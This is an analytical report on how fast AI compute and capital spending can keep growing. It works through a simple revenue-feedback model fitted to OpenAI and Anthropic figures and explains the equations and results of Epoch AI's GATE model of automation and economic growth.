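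World compute has since grown more slowly than the example assumes, at 2.6 times a year. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute still grew fourfold a year, their combined share of the world total would double in about 19 months and reach 100% in less than four years. But their compute may also grow more slowly. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as Epoch AI supposes, its power capacity will grow 2.5 times a year. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so its compute would grow roughly 3.5 times a year. That is 1.35 times the growth rate of world compute, almost the same ratio as in the example, so the five-year estimate still looks reasonable for OpenAI.

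In practice, the limit would come before the share reached 80%. Google and Meta need much of their compute for their own businesses, and much of the rest is committed under long contracts. Other leading developers are also trying to increase their compute faster than the world total grows, and the five in the table already had more than a third of that total.

### What it would cost to keep growing fourfold

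Once the leading companies can't increase their share, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does. With price-performance improving 49% a year, capital spending would have to grow

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year.

If price-performance improved by only 30% a year, closer to its longer-run rate, spending would have to triple.

Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is about 3% of US output and almost 1% of gross world product. That makes $1 trillion a possible starting point for 2027. The table shows how spending would grow from there, in trillions of dollars, if the economy stayed the same size. The middle columns show spending if world compute grows fourfold a year, and the last two show it if compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

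| | Capex for 4× growth | Share of US output | Share of world output | Capex for 2.5× growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 3% | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 2028 | 2.7 | 8% | 3% | 1.7 | 2% |
| 2029 | 7.2 | 22% | 7% | 2.8 | 3% |
| 2030 | 19.3 | 58% | 19% | 4.7 | 5% |

Fourfold growth would take more than half of US output by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that it could continue only if AI made the economy grow far faster. Even growth at the recent pace would take about 5% of world output by 2030, and the hyperscalers are already spending about as much as their operations bring in.

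Chip makers are preparing for far less than fourfold growth. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect TSMC's capital spending to reach $75 billion in 2027, about a fifth more than in 2026, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC's spending doesn't have to grow as fast as AI compute, because newer designs get more computation from each wafer and TSMC can move some production from phones to AI. But AI chips already compete for all the capacity on its most advanced lines, so TSMC can't rely on shifting production for long.

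Lead times could slow growth even if money were available. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing what it earns, since larger projects need new buildings, then new power plants and eventually new chip fabs. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

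That estimate assumes that investors wait to see the returns from one round before they pay for the next. So far, they have waited less than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and lenders financed Anthropic's chips before the revenue arrived. The estimate may be more accurate for fabs, whose owners have been more cautious than AI investors. Companies can also pay to build faster, which Epoch AI's GATE model represents with a formula for adjustment costs.

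### Local opposition and export controls

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

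The United States as a whole has enough electricity for the next stage of the build-out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. Dylan Patel also doesn't expect power to hold back AI there. But a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as roughly a million homes, and people nearby may have to share their water supply with it or help pay for new power lines, even though most of its customers live elsewhere.

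More efficient chips won't settle these disputes. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar of chips uses roughly as much power as before. If spending continues to grow 68% a year, the power new chips need will double about every 16 months.

Developers who lose a vote can move to another town, so 41 measures probably won't reduce the country's compute much by themselves. Each move delays the project, though, because the developer has to find land and a power connection again and apply for new permits. Some of this delay may not matter as long as chips are the scarcest input, because the chips for a blocked site can go to another one. It would matter more from 2028 if TSMC's new fabs ease the chip shortage and more towns have rejected data centers by then.

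National governments have so far had more effect on who gets chips than on how many exist. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China. New US export controls then closed most of that market, and American chip designers bought that supply instead. In March 2026, uncertainty over the rules held up sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, so Nvidia moved that production capacity to its Rubin chips for American customers. CNAS, which favors strict controls on China, argues that during a shortage every chip exported there is one fewer for American companies and their allies. This is true only while suppliers can't expand production. Over several years, sales to China could help pay for new fabs.

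### If compute growth slows

AI companies' total compute would keep growing even if their capital spending stopped growing. Suppose the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, from about 38 units to 100, an increase of 62. If spending then stays flat, the same money buys another 62 units the next year, or 92 if chips provide 49% more compute per dollar. The table continues the calculation for three years and leaves out the small number of chips that wear out.

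| Years of flat spending | Chips don't improve | Chips improve 49% a year | Growth had continued at 2.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 192 | 260 |
| 2 | 223 | 328 | 676 |
| 3 | 285 | 532 | 1,758 |

As chips improve, world compute would still grow more than fivefold in three years. But the total would be less than a third of what the present trend would produce, and annual growth would fall from 2.6 times to 1.9 times and then to about 1.6 times. If spending fell, compute would grow even more slowly.

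For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop abruptly if the leading companies run out of room to grow around 2029. The companies could still do research and train new models with the compute they had. But they couldn't keep increasing training compute at the current rate for long. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's compute is now growing by a factor of only 2.6 a year.

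For a year or two, a company could keep making its largest training runs bigger by giving them a larger share of its chips. That would leave less compute for customers, which would reduce its revenue, or for experiments, which would make it harder to find more efficient software.

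## What extra compute buys, and when the loop speeds up

A company with more chips can improve its AI by putting more compute into training a model, running more experiments to find better training methods, or letting a finished model do more computation on each answer. The revenue loop speeds up only if the resulting capability gains bring in enough money to pay for even faster growth in compute.

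### Larger training runs

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much capability extra training compute adds. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, as Altman claims in *Three Observations*. In three families of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 points on average.

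These points are easier to interpret when converted to a "time horizon", a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.39 points makes the time horizon about four times as long.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training reinforces whatever led to success. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, for models of very different sizes, error on mathematical problems fell predictably as this training used more compute. Larger models learned more from the same amount. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which draws on more than 400,000 hours of chip time, reports that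 performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases and levels off at a ceiling. Many changes to the training method only brought a model to its ceiling sooner, while a larger model raised the ceiling. A company that keeps adding reinforcement learning to the same model should therefore expect smaller and smaller gains.

A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5 broke that pattern by using less than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 0.56 points higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. OpenAI trained a smaller model and put more of the effort into the stages after pretraining.

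### More experiments and longer answers

Experiments take most of the research compute at the companies that Denain and Wu examined, partly because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, but it became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4.

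More experiment compute lets a company try more ideas and test them at a realistic size. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances and ran some small tests reports that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers disagree about how much a company could make up for a shortage of experiment compute with more or better researchers, human or AI.

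Finally, extra compute can be used while a model answers a question. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first of them did as well as an ordinary model would have with about ten times the training compute. But the company pays for a training run once, and it pays for the extra computation every time someone asks a question. Training a larger model may not reduce this cost. On arithmetic and algorithmic problems, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that larger models solved harder problems but finds no strong evidence that they worked more efficiently.

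AI companies also use inference compute in their own research. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### How much progress comes from compute and how much from software

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. They estimate that software progress would have added about 0.30 points a year, slightly more than half of the total, even if training compute had stayed the same. The other 0.25 points would take about 4.5-fold growth in training compute, close to the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs.

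*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a much larger share. It compares the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Software mattered more for small models, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period.

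Their comparison probably overstates compute's share at the frontier. It runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and training compute for the top models in the data rose almost 5,000-fold. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, before Llama 2 came out, so the leading developers' compute grew much less. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the progress in reasoning models.

Estimates of software progress differ even more, partly because researchers measure different things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons instead of benchmark scores. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment with small models trained with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates savings in running finished models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress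 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score.

| What the estimate measures | Source | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained with public methods and data | Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6× |
| Savings in running finished models | *The Price of Progress* | 3× |
| Training compute for a given time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× |
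| Improvements shared by all developers | Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× (7.5× over the whole period) |
| Leading models on many benchmarks | Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Least compute to reach a given score | MIRI | 60× |

The 60-fold figure is a better guide to how quickly other developers can catch up than to how quickly the leaders advance. A developer that is catching up can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which takes much less compute but is possible only once the stronger model exists.

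Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10-fold software progress a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, this guess covers all stages of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that uncertainty about software progress mattered more to forecasts of the research loop than all the other inputs combined.

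Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' gains rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points per year around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. But when they ran the same test on artificial data with no acceleration, the test falsely detected one 38% of the time.

### Does software progress depend on compute?

If software efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone could explain so large a gain, since the two models' designs are fairly similar. Its review suggests that better training data and a few inventions that save more compute as training runs grow also contributed.

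Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how the savings change with scale. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

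Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of what researchers have measured as software progress came from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, and such gains would stop when training runs stopped growing.

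The study extrapolates a long way, because its largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and leading models have many billions. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and doesn't test data improvements experimentally.

The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment supports the other explanation, better data. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these suggests a 44-fold gain, but the combined improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements saved less compute together than their separate savings implied, so combining the savings from individual inventions can overstate software progress.

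Even this experiment may understate the value of compute for software. Large models can use text that would be wasted on small ones, so careful data filtering may matter less to them. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't measure.

Capability also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than inventions that depend on scale do. Software progress may still depend on compute, because OpenAI's research budget, most of which pays for experiments, was growing rapidly.

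Whitfill and colleagues assume the strongest form of dependence, in which experiment compute is the only input to software progress. Under this assumption, if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons also halves. With OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 in their model, instead of 2029. The delay would be shorter if researchers could find better methods without more compute.

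### Illustration: a small model of the loop

A simple model can connect these gains to revenue. Let C be a company's compute and S its software efficiency, so SC is its effective compute. Let R be its yearly revenue, p the compute a dollar buys, and k the company's spending on compute per dollar of revenue. Each year the company loses a share d of its compute as chips wear out. A stands for everything else that affects revenue, and stays fixed.

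R = A(SC)ᵉ

yearly change in C = pkR − dC

The exponent e measures how strongly revenue responds to effective compute. If e is 0.5, a company needs four times the effective compute to double its revenue. If e is 1, twice the effective compute is enough.

The model uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of yearly multipliers. Threefold growth, for example, is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Dividing the second equation by C gives the growth rate of compute:

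g_C = pkR/C − d.

For this rate to stay constant, pkR has to grow as fast as C. If k is constant, pkR grows at the rate g_p + e(g_S + g_C). Setting that equal to g_C gives

g_C = (e·g_S + g_p) / (1 − e).

The formula no longer includes depreciation. If chips wear out faster, the company has less compute at any given time, but its long-run growth rate is the same.

When e is below 1, growth settles at this rate. When e is 1 or above and software or chips keep improving, growth accelerates, because each increase in compute brings in at least proportionally more money for new compute. This continues until the company runs short of something else, such as chips, power or customers.

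This is a simple case of a rule from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of its links' elasticities. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that 1% more effective compute lengthens a model's time horizon by about 0.62%. If a 1% longer time horizon raised revenue by 0.74%, e would be 0.62 × 0.74 ≈ 0.46.

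Altman's argument in *Three Observations* fits the same formula. If a tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by five, e is about 0.70, and if it multiplies value by ten, e is 1. Altman claims that this multiplier keeps rising, which amounts to claiming that e will eventually pass 1, at least for AI's value to society.

### Working the model with OpenAI's figures

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate rose tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that its compute rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Suppose software improved 3 times a year, or ninefold over the two years, and price-performance improved 1.3 times a year. Then

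e = ln 10 ÷ (ln 17 + ln 9) ≈ 0.46

g_C = (0.46 × 1.10 + 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.4,

which is growth of about 4.1 times a year. OpenAI's compute did grow about 4.1 times a year.

The match proves little, because it is close to an identity. The value of e comes from OpenAI's actual growth in revenue and compute, so the model has to reproduce the revenue growth. The formula then reduces to growth in compute equalling growth in revenue times growth in price-performance (3.16 × 1.3 ≈ 4.1). It would fit equally well if investors' enthusiasm had raised compute and diffusion had independently raised revenue.

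The match does suggest that OpenAI's spending on compute per dollar of revenue was fairly stable. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and TechSpot puts its revenue at $13 billion, so k was about 1.2. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. If its revenue that year is about $35 billion, midway between the company's run rates in January and November, k will be about 1.4.

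The assumed rate of software progress barely changes the match, but it does change what the model predicts if customers become less responsive. The table repeats the calculation for three rates.

| Assumed software progress per year | e that fits OpenAI's figures | Compute growth per year | Compute growth per year if e halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 4.1× | 1.6× |
| 3× | 0.46 | 4.1× | 1.9× |
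| 10× | 0.31 | 4.1× | 2.1× |

In the middle row, halving e to 0.23 slows compute growth to about 2 times a year and revenue growth to about 1.5 times a year. Faster software progress reduces the slowdown because it keeps raising effective compute even when the company buys fewer chips.

Anthropic's figures fit the model badly. Between 2023 and 2025, its revenue rose about 112-fold, from almost nothing, and its compute spending rose about 17-fold. With the same assumptions about software and chip prices, e is 0.85, and the formula predicts that compute will grow about 3,000-fold a year. Anthropic's compute actually grew roughly fivefold a year, because its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $10.60 to $1.60. An exponent fitted to a young company's sales is therefore a poor guide to its future growth.

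Chip supply would also limit growth long before e reached 1. If software improves threefold each year, an e of 0.6 implies tenfold yearly growth in compute, and an e of 0.8 implies 300-fold growth. The world's stock of AI compute is growing only about 2.6-fold per year.

### If software progress comes from compute

The formula treats software progress as independent of compute. Suppose instead, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that software improves only as fast as compute growth allows, so that g_S = s·g_C. Software growth of 3 times a year alongside compute growth of 4.1 times gives an s of about 0.78. The steady rate becomes

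g_C = g_p / (1 − e(1 + s)).

Compute now raises revenue both directly and through better software, so growth accelerates once e reaches 1 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.56, well below 1. OpenAI's fitted value is 0.46, so a modest increase in customers' response could be enough to speed up the loop.

For the same reason, a weaker response slows compute growth more when software progress depends on scale. If e halves, compute growth falls to 1.6 times a year, compared with 1.9 times when software improves at a fixed rate. Slower compute growth also slows software progress, which further reduces revenue growth. Evidence that software progress depends on scale therefore makes both acceleration and a sharp slowdown more plausible.

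### Borrowing and saturation

Suppose investors let OpenAI double k, its spending on compute per dollar of revenue, and keep it at the higher level. If software improves 3-fold a year and chips depreciate at 20% a year, compute grows 9.6-fold in the first year, 5.3-fold in the second and 4.5-fold in the third. Growth then settles back toward its old long-run rate of 4.1-fold a year. Compute ends up about 3.6 times what it would otherwise have been, which puts the company about 11 months ahead of its old path.

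To keep growth above that rate, investors would have to keep raising k, and would eventually be lending far more than the company could repay. If they withdrew support and k halved, the company would fall about 11 months behind its old path. Its growth would slow for several years and then recover, provided it survived and its customers still responded to better models in the same way.

A saturating market lowers the growth rate itself. If there is a limit to what customers will ever spend on AI, and revenue approaches it along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the effective value of e is proportional to the unused share of the market. The table starts from an e of 0.46 and again assumes that software improves 3 times a year at every stage. Each growth rate is the rate at which compute would eventually grow if e stayed at its value for that stage.

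| Revenue as a share of the ceiling | Effective e | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.46 | 4.1× |
| 50% | 0.23 | 1.9× |
| 80% | 0.09 | 1.5× |
| 100% | 0 | 1.3× |

Once revenue reaches the ceiling, it stops growing, and the company's compute increases only because the same budget buys better chips each year. A new capability can raise the ceiling by giving customers something else to pay for, as coding agents did in late 2025. OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn 2026 would imply an e near zero, but two months is too short to tell a temporary loss of customers from a lasting limit on demand.

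## Epoch AI's GATE model

The small model in the previous section follows one company that buys compute with its revenue. In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a far more detailed model that applies a similar cycle to the whole world economy. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in the paper *GATE*. The name is short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", and "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and technical progress rather than assuming them.

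In GATE, investment pays for compute, and AI systems trained and run on that compute take over tasks from human workers. This raises output, which leaves more to invest. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts of what would happen if the model's assumptions held, not as its own predictions. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers the exact numbers much less reliable.

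### From research and chips to effective compute

GATE measures AI resources as effective compute, C:

C = Q × S

Q is the world's stock of physical compute, in operations per year. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform.

Research spending improves both kinds of efficiency through the same formula. If X stands for either H or S,

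growth rate of X = θ × X^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

The table defines the symbols and gives the default values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Efficiency at the start of 2025 | 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar | 1 |
| I | Research spending per year | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| λ | How strongly spending speeds up progress | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | How quickly new gains become harder to find | 0.077 | 0.32 |
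| θ | A constant that fits the formula to the starting growth rate | 0.192 | 0.031 |
| Λ | A brake that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency nears its ceiling | ceiling of 10²³ | ceiling of 10,000 |

With these values, hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70%. The slowdown follows a logarithmic scale, so software is halfway to its ceiling of 10,000 once it has become 100 times as efficient. At that point, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be.

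In this formula, doubling research spending speeds up software progress by only 10%, while each doubling of software efficiency slows later progress by 20%. To keep software improving at the same rate through one doubling of efficiency, research spending has to rise nearly fivefold, even before the brake takes effect.

GATE's starting rate of software progress is also low compared with later estimates. At Epoch AI's 2026 best guess of tenfold progress a year, software would reach GATE's default ceiling in four years. Erdil and colleagues call the ceiling highly speculative and let users set it from 50 to 100,000,000.

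The stock of physical compute changes as companies install chips and old ones fail:

yearly change in Q = H × I_q − δQ

I_q is the value of the newly installed chips at ordinary prices, and δ is the share of the stock that fails each year. The default δ of 30% comes from chip failures in Titan, an American supercomputer. Better software immediately raises the output of every chip in the stock, while better hardware benefits only chips bought afterwards. GATE also caps usable compute to limit waste heat, but the cap is about 20 billion times the starting stock.

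### The cost of buying compute quickly

Chip makers can't expand overnight, so the faster companies add compute, the more they pay for it. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

I_Q = Q ÷ (χaH) × [(1 + aHI_q/Q)^χ − 1]

I_Q is what companies spend in total, and I_q is the value of the compute they get. The timescale a, 2 years by default, is roughly how long supply takes to expand without large extra costs. Erdil and colleagues base it on the construction times of 635 chip fabs. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply costs rise.

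If companies install as much compute in a year as the world already has, HI_q/Q is 1 and the term in square brackets is 3⁴ − 1 = 80. Dividing by χa, which is 8, gives 10, so each dollar's worth of compute costs $10. The last column of the table shows the cost of adding slightly more compute at each rate.

| New compute in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost of a dollar's worth | Cost of the last dollar's worth |
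|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.73 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $8 |
| 100% | $10 | $27 |
| 200% | $39 | $125 |
| 300% | $100 | $343 |

These costs are very uncertain. Users can set χ between 3 and 5 and a between 1 and 4 years. Across those ranges, the average cost at a rate of 100% runs from $2.33 to $156.

GATE starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute and a stock of about 10²⁸ operations a year, worth about $10 billion at the price of H100s. Under the formula, that spending adds new compute at a rate of 128% of the stock a year. With chip failures subtracted, the stock grows at a rate equivalent to 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI later measured. But the match depends on the size of the starting stock. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates of world compute that are 10 to 30 times larger, but reduce these estimates because AI could not have used all of that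 compute. With a stock ten times as large, the same spending would produce growth of only about 24% a year.

The paper's appendix illustrates adjustment costs with a milder case, in which χ is 2, a is one year, and companies spend as much in a year as the existing stock is worth. The formula gives a loss of about 27% of the money in this case, not the roughly 70% stated in the appendix. With the default values for compute, the loss is 63%.

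### Automated tasks and digital workers

In GATE, compute is used to train AI systems and to run them. Training compute accumulates as if the whole world were working on a single training run that never ends. It starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. A model that reasons for longer can do tasks that would otherwise need a larger training run. GATE allows up to 100,000 times as much inference compute per task, and each 100-fold increase replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, so longer reasoning can replace at most a 316-fold increase in training compute.

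The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on training compute after this adjustment, which the formula below calls C_T:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C_T/C_low) ÷ log(C_full/C_low)

C_full is the amount at which AI can do every task in the economy, 10³⁶·⁵ operations by default. Erdil and colleagues take this value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates partly on the human brain and on evolution. C_low, the amount at which further automation begins, is about 4 × 10³⁰ under the default settings, and f stays at 10% below it.

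At the start, C_T is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Effective training compute therefore has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any additional tasks. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points to f until AI can do all tasks.

GATE then calculates how many "digital workers" the available compute can run. Tasks have an index i that goes from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Matching one human worker on task i for a year takes at least

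R_i = 10^(15 + 9i) operations.

An H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so it could run roughly 30 million workers on the easiest task. On the hardest task, one worker would need about 30 H100s. These figures are based on software efficiency in 2025, and each worker needs less compute as software improves. Workers need more compute when a task requires more training than the largest model has received. If the model has a tenth of the required training, each worker needs 100 times as much compute.

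GATE leaves out the delay between when AI can do a task and when employers use it for that task, a delay that worries Amodei.

### How partial automation raises output

World output, Y, depends on labor and ordinary capital:

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

K is the stock of capital other than compute, and A is general productivity, which stays constant. Users can add a fixed factor such as land, but the default leaves it out. E is effective labor, which combines the work done on all tasks:

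E = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with i running from 0 to 1

T_i is the number of human and digital workers on task i. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of about 0.6. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones limit growth across the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

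Its size is easy to calculate if we assume that AI supplies unlimited labor on some tasks and none on the rest, and that the stock of capital stays the same. The table shows the maximum output as a multiple of its original level.

| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers stop working | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 2.0× | 3.1× |
| 70% | 3.3× | 7.3× |
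| 90% | 10× | 45× |

GATE assumes by default that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately and at no cost. Raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% could then increase output by about half. Output would grow about 23% a year if this took two years, but only about 4% a year if it took ten. Because tasks are complements, partial automation can raise output only so much, but growth can still be very fast for a short time if AI reaches new tasks quickly. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as its extent, and that speed depends on how much the world invests.

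### The planner who replaces the revenue loop

In GATE, a single "social planner" decides how much to invest. The planner divides each year's world output among five uses: consumption, compute, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital. It also divides compute between training and running AI. Its aim is to maximize people's total satisfaction from consumption over time:

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

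Consumption per person is c, t is time in years, and g is population growth of 0.25% a year. The planner discounts the future at a rate of β, which is 5% a year. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. At that value, someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets 37% as much satisfaction from an extra dollar.

GATE's planner knows how AI will develop and gives up consumption whenever the future benefit is worth more. It invests out of all world output, which starts at $110 trillion a year. The model has no AI companies that have to earn revenue, no customers who might switch to a cheaper model, and no lenders who might lose confidence. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates. Under these assumptions, a company in Anthropic's position could invest many times its revenue without a backstop from Broadcom.

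This is a standard simplification in economics. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that perfect competition and complete markets would lead to the same choices as the planner's, except where those choices affect third parties. Markets are complete when people can trade on every possible future outcome, including AI paying off. Real AI companies can't do this, because much of the benefit will go to customers and competitors, and no lender will accept those gains as security.

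GATE can therefore show how much the world would want to invest if someone could collect all of the benefits and knew they were coming, but not whether sales and borrowing will pay for the next round of compute.

### One extra dollar

If the planner moves one dollar from consumption to compute at the start of the simulation, the adjustment cost takes almost all of it, because spending is already running at $200 billion a year. Another dollar's worth of compute costs about $45, so the extra dollar buys a little over 2 cents' worth, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a year.

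The planner could use this compute to run almost three more digital workers on the hardest task that AI can already do. They would add almost nothing to output, because tasks are complements and the existing stock of compute could already run over a trillion workers on that task.

Training is the better use, although it brings no immediate return. C_T is still far below the level at which further automation begins, so the extra compute only helps the world reach that level slightly sooner. The chips also fail at 30% a year, so only about half are left after two years. A company that needed to show its lenders revenue within five years might reject the investment. The planner accepts it because each new task that AI takes over will later raise world output.

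When that happens, the planner divides the extra output among its five uses. In the first year of the default simulation, 24% of world output goes to AI. If that share held, 24 cents of each extra dollar of output would go back into AI. Each dollar spent on AI buys more compute as chips and software improve, and less if the planner tries to expand too quickly.

### What the simulations show

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output can grow more than 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth of more than 30% a year, which they call "explosive growth", requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had expected Baumol effects to hold growth back more.

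In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely. They tested whether three optional frictions would make the results more realistic.

The first friction is an "R&D wedge", which reduces the planner's estimate of the return on research because companies capture only part of the value of what they discover. The second makes the planner unsure how much AI can automate. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner initially assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it eventually reaching all of them. The third prevents displaced workers from taking other jobs.

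The R&D wedge barely changes investment in 2025 because it applies only to research. The planner still collects the full benefit of buying chips, whereas a real company has to share that benefit with its customers. Adding uncertainty lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three frictions, output grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

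The test of uncertainty is fairly mild because, in GATE, the most optimistic possibility that the planner considers always turns out to be true. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible and stops being cautious. A user can rule out full automation, for example by setting a limit of 80% of tasks. Epoch AI reports that the results up to such a limit are generally similar if the limit is high enough. Under GATE's output formula, automating 80% of tasks could still raise output about 14-fold before any growth in capital.

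### Does the world invest too little in AI?

At the model's launch, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reported that under the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, and called this unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho later put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They conclude that current investment may be too low, contrary to the common view that it is a bubble.

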